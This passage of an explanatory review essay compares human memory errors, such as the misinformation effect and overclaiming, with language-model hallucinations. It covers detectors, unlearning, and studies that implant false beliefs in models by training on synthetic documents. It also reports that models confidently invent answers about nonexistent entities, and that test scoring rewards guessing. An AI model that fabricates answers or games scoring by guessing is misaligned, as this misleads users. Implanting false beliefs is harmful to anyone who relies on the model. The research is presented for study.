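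When the researchers put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare two profiles when they could read them. But models sometimes make mistakes even when the prompt contains the decisive information. On 500 everyday questions that stated the relevant constraint, four models chose wrongly 3.6% to 36.4% of the time. Many models, asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, recommend walking, presumably because short distances are associated with walking.

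Every model made fewer errors on ScientistQA questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a preference for famous names does not explain the errors. These made up 61% of the questions. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8.2% of them and 13.5% of the rest. Models may have learned more about famous people, which would make them easier to rule out. Hu and colleagues suspect that the misleading associations are between a person and a particular institution, award or field.

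### Two associations compete

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) develop this suspicion into a theory and test it. In their main example, a model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The model chooses Clapton, but the correct answer is Stewart, because both recorded for Warner Bros. and only Clapton was associated with the All-Stars.

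In the theory, a question activates several hidden "keys", each of which retrieves a learned relation that supports one of the answers. The probability of an answer is an average over the keys, weighted by how strongly the prompt activates each one:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, k)

If the model knows the relevant facts, each key leads reliably to its own answer, and the result depends on which key is stronger. Let R be the key that leads to the right answer, W the key that leads to the wrong one, and q the wording of the question. Then

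P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(R) / π(W)] × [P(q | R) / P(q | W)]

Here π is how common a key was in the training text, and P(q | R) is how strongly that text linked the wording to key R. Suppose W was three times as common as R, but the wording fits R twice as well. If we treat the two sides as equal, the odds are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so the model gives the right answer, R, a probability of only 40% and the wrong answer, W, 60%, even though the wording favors R.

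The second formula assumes that nothing else in the prompt favors either key, and that the model's associations match how often things occurred together in training. The keys are a way to describe the model's behavior, and nobody has observed them directly. Tong and colleagues suggest that "Warner Bros. Records" points too strongly to Clapton, but "All-Stars" also points to him if the model gives too little weight to the word "not". Hu and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with Tong and colleagues' paper, offer the second kind of explanation for why a model might answer "Einstein" when asked about a physicist who "did not formulate" special relativity. Removing each phrase separately would help show which one misleads the model.

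### Removing a keyword

Tong and colleagues removed phrases from ScientistQA questions by replacing the model's input vectors for one keyword, such as an award or a university, with an average vector. They left the rest of the question unchanged. They measured the model's preference between the two scientists as the difference in average log-probability per token of their names, and calculated how far that preference moved after the replacement.

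Removing a keyword changed this preference by an average of 0.45 for questions the model had answered incorrectly and 0.50 for those it had answered correctly. With natural logarithms, a change of 0.45 shifts the ratio of the names' per-token probabilities by a factor of about 1.6. One keyword can have a large influence, but this doesn't indicate an error, because correct answers depended on single keywords at least as much.

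In a separate test, the model described each scientist freely. It mentioned a keyword more often for the scientist whose profile had supplied it, by 34 percentage points for questions the model answered wrongly and 32 for those it answered correctly. Some difference between the scientists is expected if the model learned the profiles well. Strong associations between people and their attributes are mostly knowledge, and they mislead the model only when they outweigh the fact that should decide the question.

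Right and wrong answers differed most clearly in how keywords worked together. Two keywords pushed the model toward opposite answers in 19.3% of pairs when the model answered wrongly and 13.7% when it answered correctly. This fits the idea of competition, although the gap is modest.

### Training on one fact more than another

These tests don't show where the associations come from. To find out, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three existing models on facts about them. The people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. A "dose" from 0 to 1 controlled how much extra training the model received on one of the shared facts for one person, and the assignment was reversed for the other person.

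The researchers then asked questions that mentioned one or the other of the two competing facts. The scores show how much the model's preference between the two people depended on which fact the question mentioned:

| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.25 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0.75 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
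| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

Preference rose with the dose in all three models. Because the researchers controlled the training, this is good evidence that repetition can cause such a preference, even when the repeated fact is true of both people. At the highest dose, the effect was nearly nine times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. The researchers measured preferences rather than wrong answers and trained only the last four blocks of layers, so we can't infer from their results how many ordinary errors arise this way.

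It also fits the finding about fame. The experiment varied how often a model read a particular fact about a person, and that frequency can be high for an obscure scientist and low for a famous one.

### Detecting the error by removing its cause

The theory suggests that we can find these errors by removing clues one at a time. If "Warner Bros. Records" led the model to Clapton, removing it should make the model rely more on the "All-Stars" clue and move toward Stewart. Removing "All-Stars" next should then have a large effect. But if the model had correctly chosen Stewart because of the "All-Stars" clue, removing that clue would leave only a record label that fits both men. The model should become unsure, and removing anything else should have less effect.

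Tong and colleagues' detector follows this reasoning in two stages. It blanks out each keyword to find the influential ones, then deletes an influential keyword and repeats the test on those that remain. A classifier learns from both sets of changes to predict whether the original answer was right. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on ScientistQA:

| Detector | Questions whose facts the model knows | All questions |
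|---|---|---|
| Two-stage keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 |
| A hidden-state probe from 2026 | 0.730 | 0.646 |
| SAPLMA, the 2023 probe | 0.671 | 0.657 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 |
| Checking against both scientists' profiles | 0.926 | 0.987 |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance, as expected for errors that a model repeats. Keyword removal did much better without any outside information, especially when the model knew the facts. A detector trained only on questions about scientists reached 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. It transferred better than the hidden-state probes did between financial datasets, but the new questions had the same two-choice form as the training questions.

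The method is limited because it needs two candidate answers. For open-ended questions, the researchers used another language model to supply an alternative answer. The detector's AUROC was then 0.919 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, and 0.747 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The full procedure also requires running the model many times per question, although a version that tests only the most promising keywords needs fewer runs and was nearly as accurate.

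It is less clear that the detector works for the reason the theory gives. Tong and colleagues sorted errors by apparent cause and attributed 57% of those on known ScientistQA questions to a distracting association. They attributed only 11% of TriviaQA errors to this cause, yet the detector had its best result there (0.949). On GSM8K, the share was 47% and the detector did worst. They caution that the shares are not strictly comparable because the sorting method differed between datasets. Still, the detector must be picking up something besides competition between a misleading keyword and a decisive one.

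### Is it the same mistake?

Both kinds of error contain real details. Students who accepted a recombined face had seen every part of it, and Clapton did record for Warner Bros. The process behind each error also produces correct answers. A vivid memory usually comes from a real event, and a strong association between a person and a record label is usually useful.

A person in a source-monitoring experiment judges what happened on a past occasion, using details that came from that occasion or from imagining it. A model answering a ScientistQA question instead decides which of two people fits a description. Its answers to the separate questions suggest that it may have stored the right attributes for each person, but it can still choose wrongly when a question involves both. This is closer to the mistake people make with the question about Moses and the ark, when they fail to use what they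 know about Noah. GPT-4.1's errors on recombined pairs are a better counterpart to human conjunction errors. In those errors, the model accepted a person and a place that had both appeared in its list but never together.

Models also have less evidence of where a fact came from than people, who retain some sensory detail, even if it is unreliable. Standard pretraining adjusts one shared set of weights to predict text and does not require a model to keep a separate record of which document a fact came from. A model can often name the source of a famous line from *Hamlet*, but only because many texts mention the play and the line together. That association can be wrong in the same way as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace.

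A developer could try to supply the missing source label by attaching an identifier to each training document and training the model to output the identifier along with the fact. The model would then have to recall both, and it could still attach a real identifier to the wrong fact. But a person could check the fact against the document, which they can't do with a remembered voice.

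## Does later misinformation replace the original memory?

Misleading information makes people less accurate about an event they saw earlier, but much of this loss can occur without damage to the original memory. Some people never formed the memory, and others still have it but trust the later report more. A small loss remains in tests designed to rule out these explanations, and researchers still disagree about its cause. In a language model, a false statement in the prompt can't erase a fact stored in the weights, because processing a prompt doesn't change them. Training on false statements does change the weights, but researchers have often recovered facts that such changes seemed to remove.

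### The stop sign and the yield sign

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides of a car hitting a pedestrian. In one slide, a red Datsun stood at an intersection with either a stop sign or a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign. For some students, this question had "yield sign" in place of "stop sign". The sign in the question was correct for 95 students and wrong for 100.

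After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students saw pairs of slides and chose the one they had seen before from each pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Of the students whose question had named the correct sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one. Psychologists call this loss of accuracy the misinformation effect.

The gap of 34 percentage points overstates the harm, because naming the correct sign probably helped the first group. A larger experiment with 648 students therefore included a group whose question mentioned no sign. Misleading questions still lowered accuracy, and did so more when asked just before the test (31.5% correct) than immediately after the slides (46%). Loftus and colleagues suggest that a weaker memory is easier to alter. However, students whose question mentioned no sign were already at chance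 after two days, so little memory can have been left to alter at the longer delays.

The students also rated their confidence. Overall, they were more confident when they were right, but those who read the misleading question just before the test were more confident when they were wrong.

Later studies have reproduced the basic effect many times. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies with 59,079 participants and finds an average loss of about 0.74 standard deviations. The results vary so much that the review suggests treating the effect as several related phenomena. Loftus, Sutton and Dianat (2025), in *The history of an idea*, trace the research to its use with modern technology, including chatbots that mislead witnesses.

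### Overwritten, blocked or never there?

Early on, Loftus proposed that the new information replaces the old. *And That's the Way It Was* (Nuest, 1993), a master's thesis on the effect, compares this to saving a changed computer file under its old name. If this overwriting account is right, no hint or question can bring back the stop sign. The main alternative is coexistence, in which the person keeps both versions. The newer one may block the older one, so the stop sign doesn't come to mind without the right cue.

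Some evidence seemed to show that misinformation changes the memory itself. In a 1977 experiment by Loftus, people saw a green car drive past an accident and then read a question that called it blue. When they later picked the car's color from a wheel of 30, their choices shifted from green toward blue. This shift suggests that the two colors had merged in memory, but people who remembered both might also have chosen a color in between.

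Loftus and colleagues tested two simpler explanations of the stop-sign result. One was that students remembered the sign but went along with the questionnaire. After the test, the researchers told 90 students that a question might have mentioned the wrong sign, and asked them which sign they had seen and which the question had named. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen wrongly on the test, only two identified both signs correctly. Few of the others could have been knowingly hiding what they remembered.

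The other explanation was that students had never noticed the sign. When 90 people filled in a diagram of the scene right after seeing the slides, 45% drew or named the correct sign. Many had clearly noticed it, but perhaps half had not, and a misleading question could add a sign to those people's memory without replacing anything.

Loftus and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether misinformation alters the original memory or coexists with it. When people fail to recall the original, this doesn't prove that the memory will never return, because it is always possible that the experimenter used the wrong cue.

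### How guessing can imitate memory loss

In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard test would show a misinformation effect even if every original memory were intact. In their experiments, people saw slides of a maintenance man with a tool, such as a hammer, and then read a text that called it a screwdriver. The standard test offers a choice between the hammer and the screwdriver. Their modified test replaced the screwdriver with a wrench, which had appeared in neither the slides nor the text.

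A hypothetical group of 100 people shows why this matters. Suppose that 40 remember the hammer and 60 don't, whatever they read afterwards. If they read the misleading text, 30 of the 60 remember the word "screwdriver" and choose it when they can. Another 10 remember both tools but trust the text more than their own memory. Everyone else who doesn't remember the hammer guesses, and half of the guesses are right. The table gives the number of correct answers:

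| What people remember | Not misled | Misled, standard test | Misled, modified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hammer (40 people) | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Not the hammer, but "screwdriver" if they read it (30) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Neither tool (30) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total correct | 70 | 45 | 70 |

On the standard test, the misled group's score drops by 25 points, to below chance, although nobody has lost a memory. Most of the drop comes from people who would otherwise have guessed. The modified test doesn't include the screwdriver as an option, so those people have to guess, and the drop disappears.

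McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference on the modified test in any of their six experiments. People who read neutral text averaged 74.5% correct, and those who read misleading text averaged 71.5%. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no evidence that misinformation impairs memory.

### A small loss that remains

A single experiment can easily miss a difference of three points. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) combined 44 comparisons that used the modified test. Only 14 had found a significant effect, but across all 44, participants were reliably less accurate on items with misleading information (71.7% correct) than on control items (75.8%).

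The test makes any damage look smaller than it is, because someone who has lost the memory still guesses correctly half the time. If a proportion m of people remember the original and the rest guess, then

accuracy = m + (1 − m)/2, so m = 2 × accuracy − 1

The averages then imply that 51.6% of people remembered control items and 43.4% remembered items they had been misled about. On this simple account, about one in six of the original memories became unavailable, even though accuracy fell by only four percentage points.

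The average loss was 7.4 points in comparisons with a delay of at least a day, and 2.6 points when the whole experiment took place in one session. Misinformation may do more harm to older memories. But people also remembered the control items better in the studies with longer delays, perhaps because the experimenters had made the material easier. Misinformation can't damage a memory that never formed, and Payne and colleagues found larger losses where control accuracy was higher. Selective publication could also account for some of the average loss, since researchers may not have published results in which misled people did better.

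If the remaining loss is real, guessing and trust in the text can't fully explain the misinformation effect. But the modified test still can't distinguish overwriting from blocking, because a person who has lost the memory of the hammer and a person who can't retrieve it will both guess between the hammer and the wrench.

### Bringing the original back

A better way to look for surviving memories is to change the test that follows the misinformation. In 1983, Bekerian and Bowers repeated the stop-sign experiment but showed the test slides in the order of the original story. The misinformation effect disappeared. This suggests that the original memory was still there and that the order of events helped people retrieve it, although the test came without a long delay.

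Lindsay and Johnson (1989) compared two test questions. People saw a picture and read a text that mentioned objects not in the picture. One group then said whether each object had been in the picture, while another said whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The misleading text caused errors in the first group but not in the second. Nuest repeated the comparison with a week's delay, and asking about the source still prevented these errors.

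People who accept a suggested object on a yes/no test may therefore still have the information needed to trace it to the text. This fits the source-monitoring framework, in which people often judge a memory's origin quickly unless something prompts them to check. The result is weaker evidence about whether misinformation overwrites the original memory, because the text added new objects and did not contradict remembered ones. In several later studies, people who were asked about the source still said they had seen suggested details in the original event.

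Warnings give more direct evidence about the original details. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, reviewed 25 papers in which experimenters warned people after the misinformation, immediately before the memory test. Such a warning can't change how people saw the event or read the false report, so it must affect how they search their memory or choose an answer. The following averages, from studies that tested people with and without a warning, show how often they got the original details right:

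| | Not misled | Misled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 74.7% | 51.5% | 23.2 points |
| Warning before the test | 71.4% | 63.3% | 8.1 points |

The warning removed about two-thirds of the difference, mostly because misled people answered more accurately. People who had not been misled also did slightly worse, perhaps because the warning made them doubt correct memories.

On a test with two options, a warned person could choose the hammer without remembering it, just by rejecting the screwdriver. But of the review's 40 measurements of memory for original details after a warning, only four came from such tests. About 40% came from recall tests, where rejecting the false answer doesn't supply the true one. Warnings worked about equally well on recall and recognition tests, so at least some of the original memories had probably survived.

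The remaining 8.1 points do not necessarily reflect overwritten memories. Some experimenters warned participants only that the report might contain errors. The most effective warnings explained why the experimenters had planted false details, and Blank and Launay found no significant misinformation effect after these. But only three papers used that kind of warning, and its advantage became uncertain in a more conservative analysis.

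### What if the false version comes first?

Under both the blocking and overwriting theories, the second version interferes with the first. People may instead report whichever version is more active in memory. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) tested these theories with a video of a car accident made in the game *Grand Theft Auto* and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses.

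The first experiment reproduced the 1978 result online. In the second, participants chose from four answers instead of two and bet points on their choice, which gave them a reason to report what they actually remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so a wish to go along with the experimenter explains only part of it.

In the third experiment, the misleading version came before the original event, and there was no misinformation effect. If people reported the false version simply because it was more active in memory, they might still have reported it in this order. Wiechert and colleagues therefore favor blocking or a single overwritten record, but they caution that the order itself could explain the result, because people may prefer the most recent version. In another 1989 experiment, Lindsay and Johnson did find an effect when people read the false description before seeing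 the picture. Overwriting can't easily explain that result, because the picture came last and should have replaced the description.

### When a model reads a false statement

A model's parametric knowledge, the facts it can produce from its weights, stays the same while it reads a prompt. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then reads a document that says Sydney and answers "Sydney". If it is asked again without the document, under the same settings, it is as likely to answer "Canberra" as it was before. A misled witness can't be retested this way, because an experimenter can't return the witness to the moment before the misleading question.

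False information in a document can still change many of a model's answers. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, along with documents in which they had altered the answers. The models replaced a correct answer with the document's false one more than 60% of the time. They switched more often when the token probability of their original answer was low, and less often when the altered answer was far from the truth. These models are now old, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones.

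Adopting the document's answer is sometimes appropriate. Developers often supply documents because they are more recent or more reliable than the model's weights, and a user may want to know only what a document says. The 60% therefore includes both cases where the document misled the model and cases where the model treated it as an instruction. The standard human test similarly combines memory loss with trust in the text.

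Researchers could adapt the modified test to models by leaving "Sydney" in the document but offering only Canberra and Melbourne as answers. If a model chose Canberra as often as it did without the document, it would still have access to the fact. If it chose Canberra less often, that would suggest the document was blocking access to the fact, since reading a document doesn't change the model's weights.

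However, an agent that replaces a correct note with a false one and keeps no copy has overwritten the record, as in Nuest's computer file. It can then recover the fact only from its weights or another source.

### When training changes the weights

Developers can also change what a model has learned by editing selected weights or by training it further on new text. An edit might make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This is closer to the overwriting hypothesis, because the change remains when the prompt is gone. But the old information may still be in the weights even if the model gives a new answer.

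Patil, Hase and Bansal tested this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023). They used an editing method called ROME to delete facts from the model GPT-J, then looked for those facts in its intermediate hidden states and in its answers to rephrased questions. They counted a fact as recovered if it appeared in a short list of candidate answers, which happened 38% of the time. In those cases, the edit had changed the model's usual answer without removing every trace of the old one.

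In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had been trained to unlearn certain facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on the other facts, which could not be inferred from the retrained ones. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Retraining seems to have restored access to information that was still in the weights, much as the right cue can bring back a blocked memory.

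Further training can implant a false fact more thoroughly than an edit can. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared prompts, edits, and training on many artificial documents that treated a false claim as true. It tested whether the model used the claim when reasoning about related questions, whether the model defended the claim when challenged, and whether probes could distinguish the claim from genuine knowledge. Prompts and edits did poorly. Claims implanted by training often behaved much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world were easier to dislodge, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

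These last failures may occur because a fact has many connections to others. A model trained to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may also have learned that the tower was built for a fair in Paris. It could use that fact to work out the original answer even if its direct link between the tower and Paris were gone. If the model could have inferred or guessed the original answer, then recovering that answer doesn't show that a specific record survived. The ideal comparison is a model with the same related knowledge that never learned the fact itself.

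The old and new answers can also compete when both are true. In Tong and colleagues' 2026 experiment, extra training on one fact about an invented person shifted a model's preference between that person and a similar one. So even when training changes a model's answer, the model may still retain the old one.

Researchers can establish what information a model contained beforehand by saving a copy of its weights and testing the copy, whereas Loftus and colleagues could not tell which of their misled students had noticed the sign. In both cases, failing to recover the original information does not show whether it is gone. The 62% of answers that Patil and colleagues did not recover may no longer be in GPT-J's weights, or a better method might still find them.

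## Why do people and models claim knowledge of things that do not exist?

People sometimes claim to know a made-up term because it sounds familiar and they think they know its subject well. A wish to look good also seems to contribute. Language models often describe things that don't exist, especially when a question is worded as if they exist. Some models appear to decline by default when asked about an unfamiliar name. Recognizing a name suppresses that default, so a model may make up an answer when it recognizes the name but lacks the requested fact.

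### Separating knowledge from overclaiming

Overclaiming means claiming to know a term, person or fact that does not exist. In a 1972 consumer survey, Phillips and Clancy measured it by asking people how familiar they were with items that were all invented. Such a survey shows who overclaims, but not how much they know. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) uses a questionnaire that measures both. It has 120 real items and 30 invented ones, and people rate their familiarity with each from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6. The physical sciences page, for example, mixes "photon" and "plate tectonics" with the invented terms "cholarine" and "ultra-lipid".

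The scoring uses signal detection theory, with claims to know real items as hits and claims to know invented ones as false alarms. Accuracy is d′, and bias is the average of the two z values:

bias = [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A higher bias score means that a person needs less familiarity before claiming to know something. Suppose that one respondent gives a rating above 0 to 84 of the real items and 12 of the invented ones. The z values are 0.52 and −0.25, so d′ is 0.78 and bias is 0.14. A more cautious person could have the same accuracy:

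| Respondent | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed | Accuracy (d′) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 84 of 120 (70%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Cautious | 37 of 120 (31%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0.78 | −0.89 |

The bold respondent claims four times as many invented items, but is just as good at telling real items from invented ones.

Paulhus and colleagues repeat this calculation for each possible cut-off on the rating scale and average the results. In their first study, 137 students rated 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones at 1 or higher. Accuracy predicted scores on a short IQ test, with a standardized regression coefficient of 0.52. Bias predicted narcissism and how boastful and egotistical a student seemed to others in a discussion group (0.35 for both). Bias also had a small, statistically reliable association with IQ (0.17), although the paper's subtitle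 describes the measure as independent of ability.

### Showing off, or a feeling of familiarity?

People might overclaim to impress others. In one experiment by Paulhus and colleagues, 76 students answered part of the questionnaire honestly, then a similar part while trying to make the best possible impression. Their bias scores rose, even though they knew some items were invented. In another experiment, students overclaimed less when the instructions warned them that some items did not exist.

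However, students also overclaimed when their answers were anonymous, and bias was not reliably associated with a questionnaire measure of deliberate image management. Paulhus and colleagues conclude that habitual overclaimers believe their claims. Students who scored high on narcissism were also more likely to say they had seen the warning, apparently whether or not they had received it.

The rival explanation is that people infer knowledge from a feeling of familiarity. "Cholarine" resembles "chlorine", so someone who has heard of chlorine may find the word familiar or take it for a misprint, and so has more reason to claim to know it than someone who hasn't. People who know a little about a subject could therefore make more of these errors than people who know nothing about it.

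Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, tested whether people's claims of knowledge also depend on their opinion of their own expertise. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, one hundred people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In a second study, people who rated their knowledge of a particular subject, such as biology, highly overclaimed specifically in that subject.

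In a third study, the researchers warned 49 people that some terms would be made up. According to Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think*, the warning reduced overclaiming, but people who rated their own knowledge highly still overclaimed more than others. Atir and colleagues take this remaining difference as evidence that a wish to impress does not explain the link between self-rated expertise and overclaiming. The overall reduction is harder to interpret, because the warning could have stopped people from showing off or made honest people require a stronger feeling of familiarity before claiming to know a term.

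The fourth study raised people's sense of expertise directly. Some people took an easy quiz about famous US cities, some took a hard quiz about obscure places, and some took no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz then rated their knowledge of US geography more highly, and they were more likely to claim knowledge of nonexistent places such as Cashmere, Oregon. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, "Cashmere" should have been about equally familiar to all three. The easy quiz probably lowered the amount of familiarity people needed before claiming to know a place. The results for real places can't confirm this, because all three groups recognized well-known ones such as Philadelphia. People who had just done well may also have wanted to keep appearing knowledgeable.

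Real expertise seems to have the opposite effect. Atir and colleagues analyzed 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed slightly less (summarized in OBHDP, 2024, *New article in OBHDP (September 11th, 2024)*).

The evidence favors a mix of the two explanations. Instructions to make a good impression can increase overclaiming, but people also overclaim when they have little to gain from it. The Wisconsin School of Business' *Stav Atir explains why we claim to know the unknowable* similarly distinguishes overclaiming from lying, since the made-up term "annualized credit" sounds like a financial term.

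### Asking models about invented things

No study seems to have given language models the questionnaire that Paulhus and colleagues used, but several have used invented names in a similar way. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones. They discarded any combination that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. The remaining ones include "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike".

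Some of their questions asked directly whether the thing existed. Others presumed that it did, by asking what it meant, when it originated or where it was discovered. Another language model judged whether each response declined to answer. The table shows how often four models failed to decline when asked about a sample of invented terms:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
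| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

GPT-OSS and Gemini rarely accepted an invented term when asked whether it existed, but they often explained it when asked what it meant. People accept a false premise in the same way when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. The rates at which the models explained invented terms may exaggerate the problem, since a reader could work out what "myelopathy carcinomas" would be if they existed.

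A model can also do well on this test by declining too often. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest error rate of the six models tested on the full set, but it was also relatively likely to decline questions about common, real concepts. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 responses in which a model had declined, and 17% contained false statements about related things.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models in August 2026, without web search or extended reasoning. Of their 3,000 questions, 750 concerned invented people, organizations, places, scientific concepts and works. For these questions, the score depends on r, the share of responses in which the model declined or hedged, and on its stated confidence in the answers it made up:

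score = 0.75r + 0.25 × (1 − average confidence)

The scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.932. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, which means it declined or hedged at least 91% of the time. The lowest-scoring model did so at most 14% of the time. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the program that sorted the responses missed some of the caution that human readers found.

The other questions covered obscure facts, events after the models' training and values missing from a document. Across all 3,000 questions, Claude 5 Sonnet declined or hedged on 74% and GPT-5.4-mini on 28%. Recent models still differ greatly in how often they decline or hedge, at least when they can't search or reason at length.

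In some fields, invented names look just like real ones. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, points out that Latin species names follow a strict format, so a newly coined one can look authentic to a model and sometimes to a human reader.

### An invented name or an unknown fact?

Any specific answer about an invented person is wrong, so to avoid an error a model only has to detect that the name is unfamiliar. A question about a real person is harder because the model may have learned the name and several facts about the person, but not the one in question.

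Models seem to treat invented things much like rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, Jung and Gonen found a correlation of 0.76 between how often models declined to answer questions about invented concepts and about rare real ones, but only 0.32 between invented and common concepts. Şenol and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 across models between scores for invented things and for obscure facts. They asked no matching questions about well-known things, so some of this correlation could reflect how cautious each model is in general.

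Good control questions can show whether a model is only reacting to odd-sounding names. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) pairs questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia", with questions about real ones. A harder set of questions includes Vanuatu, a real country whose name might sound invented, and the capital of Nauru, a real but obscure fact.

Researchers can also check what text a model was trained on. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) uses the Pythia models, whose training text is public. Depending on the type of question, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times in that text, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

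Even a good measure of familiarity would not show whether a statement is true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses token probability to measure familiarity. True and false statements generally scored highest, familiar fictional ones came next, and statements with newly invented content scored lowest. Token probability separated familiar from unfamiliar content better than it separated truth from falsehood.

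### How recognizing a name can suppress a refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues looked for this kind of recognition inside models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into a few active "features" from a large learned set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden-state space, and many have a recognizable meaning. Some indicated whether the model recognized a name, such as that of an athlete or a film.

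Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features affect the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. On their account:

1. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default.
2. If the model recognizes the name in a question, "known entity" features suppress them.
3. If it doesn't recognize the name, they stay active and the model declines.

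The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about the invented Michael Batkin. A model without a working default of declining has to give some answer. In *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Gemma 2 2B completes the sentence about Jordan with "basketball" at a probability of 72.8%. For Batkin, its most probable answer is "golf", at only 12.1%. This answer resembles an unassociated hallucination, and its low probability would make it easier to detect.

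The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Recognizing the name seems to have suppressed the refusal. Karpathy and the paper are both strongly associated with neural networks, so this example also shows how an associative error can get past the safeguard.

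Experiments that alter the features provide evidence that they help cause these answers. Ferrando and colleagues strengthened selected features while a model processed a question. They could make it refuse questions about people and things it knew, or make up attributes for unknown ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a similar result for Claude, which said that Michael Batkin played chess when researchers activated the features for a known answer.

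Ferrando and colleagues found the features in a base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat assistant trained from it. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing mechanism for recognizing names. The features also disrupted the attention that normally carries a subject's attributes to the last token, so they affect factual recall as well as refusals.

These experiments do not explain all the invented-name errors. Gemma 3 12B gave meanings for most invented terms, so either its default refusal is weak or something suppresses it. Familiar parts of a name, such as "Melbourne" and "Short Film Festival", might activate recognition features even when the whole name is new. Jung and Gonen did not examine the models' hidden states, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

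### Comparison with human familiarity

A person who claims to know "annualized credit" and a model that credits Karpathy with a paper he didn't write may both be treating recognition as a sign that they have the relevant knowledge. Recognition is often a useful cue, because people and models usually know more about familiar names. But recognizing a name doesn't guarantee knowing the particular fact needed for the answer.

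A change in apparent expertise can affect what both people and models claim to know. A model described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, could simplify the square root of 27 but declined when told to act as a preschool student. The role increased the activity of an "I don't know" feature without removing the model's ability to answer. The easy geography quiz had the opposite effect, making people feel more expert without teaching them about Cashmere, Oregon. The resemblance is limited because the model was playing a role, whereas the quiz changed how people rated their own knowledge.

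Models may also have a counterpart to people's wish to look good. Kalai and colleagues, cited by Şenol and colleagues, argue that common tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing. This training could weaken a model's default refusal even if its features for recognizing names worked perfectly.

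## Do these errors grow with age in people and size in models?

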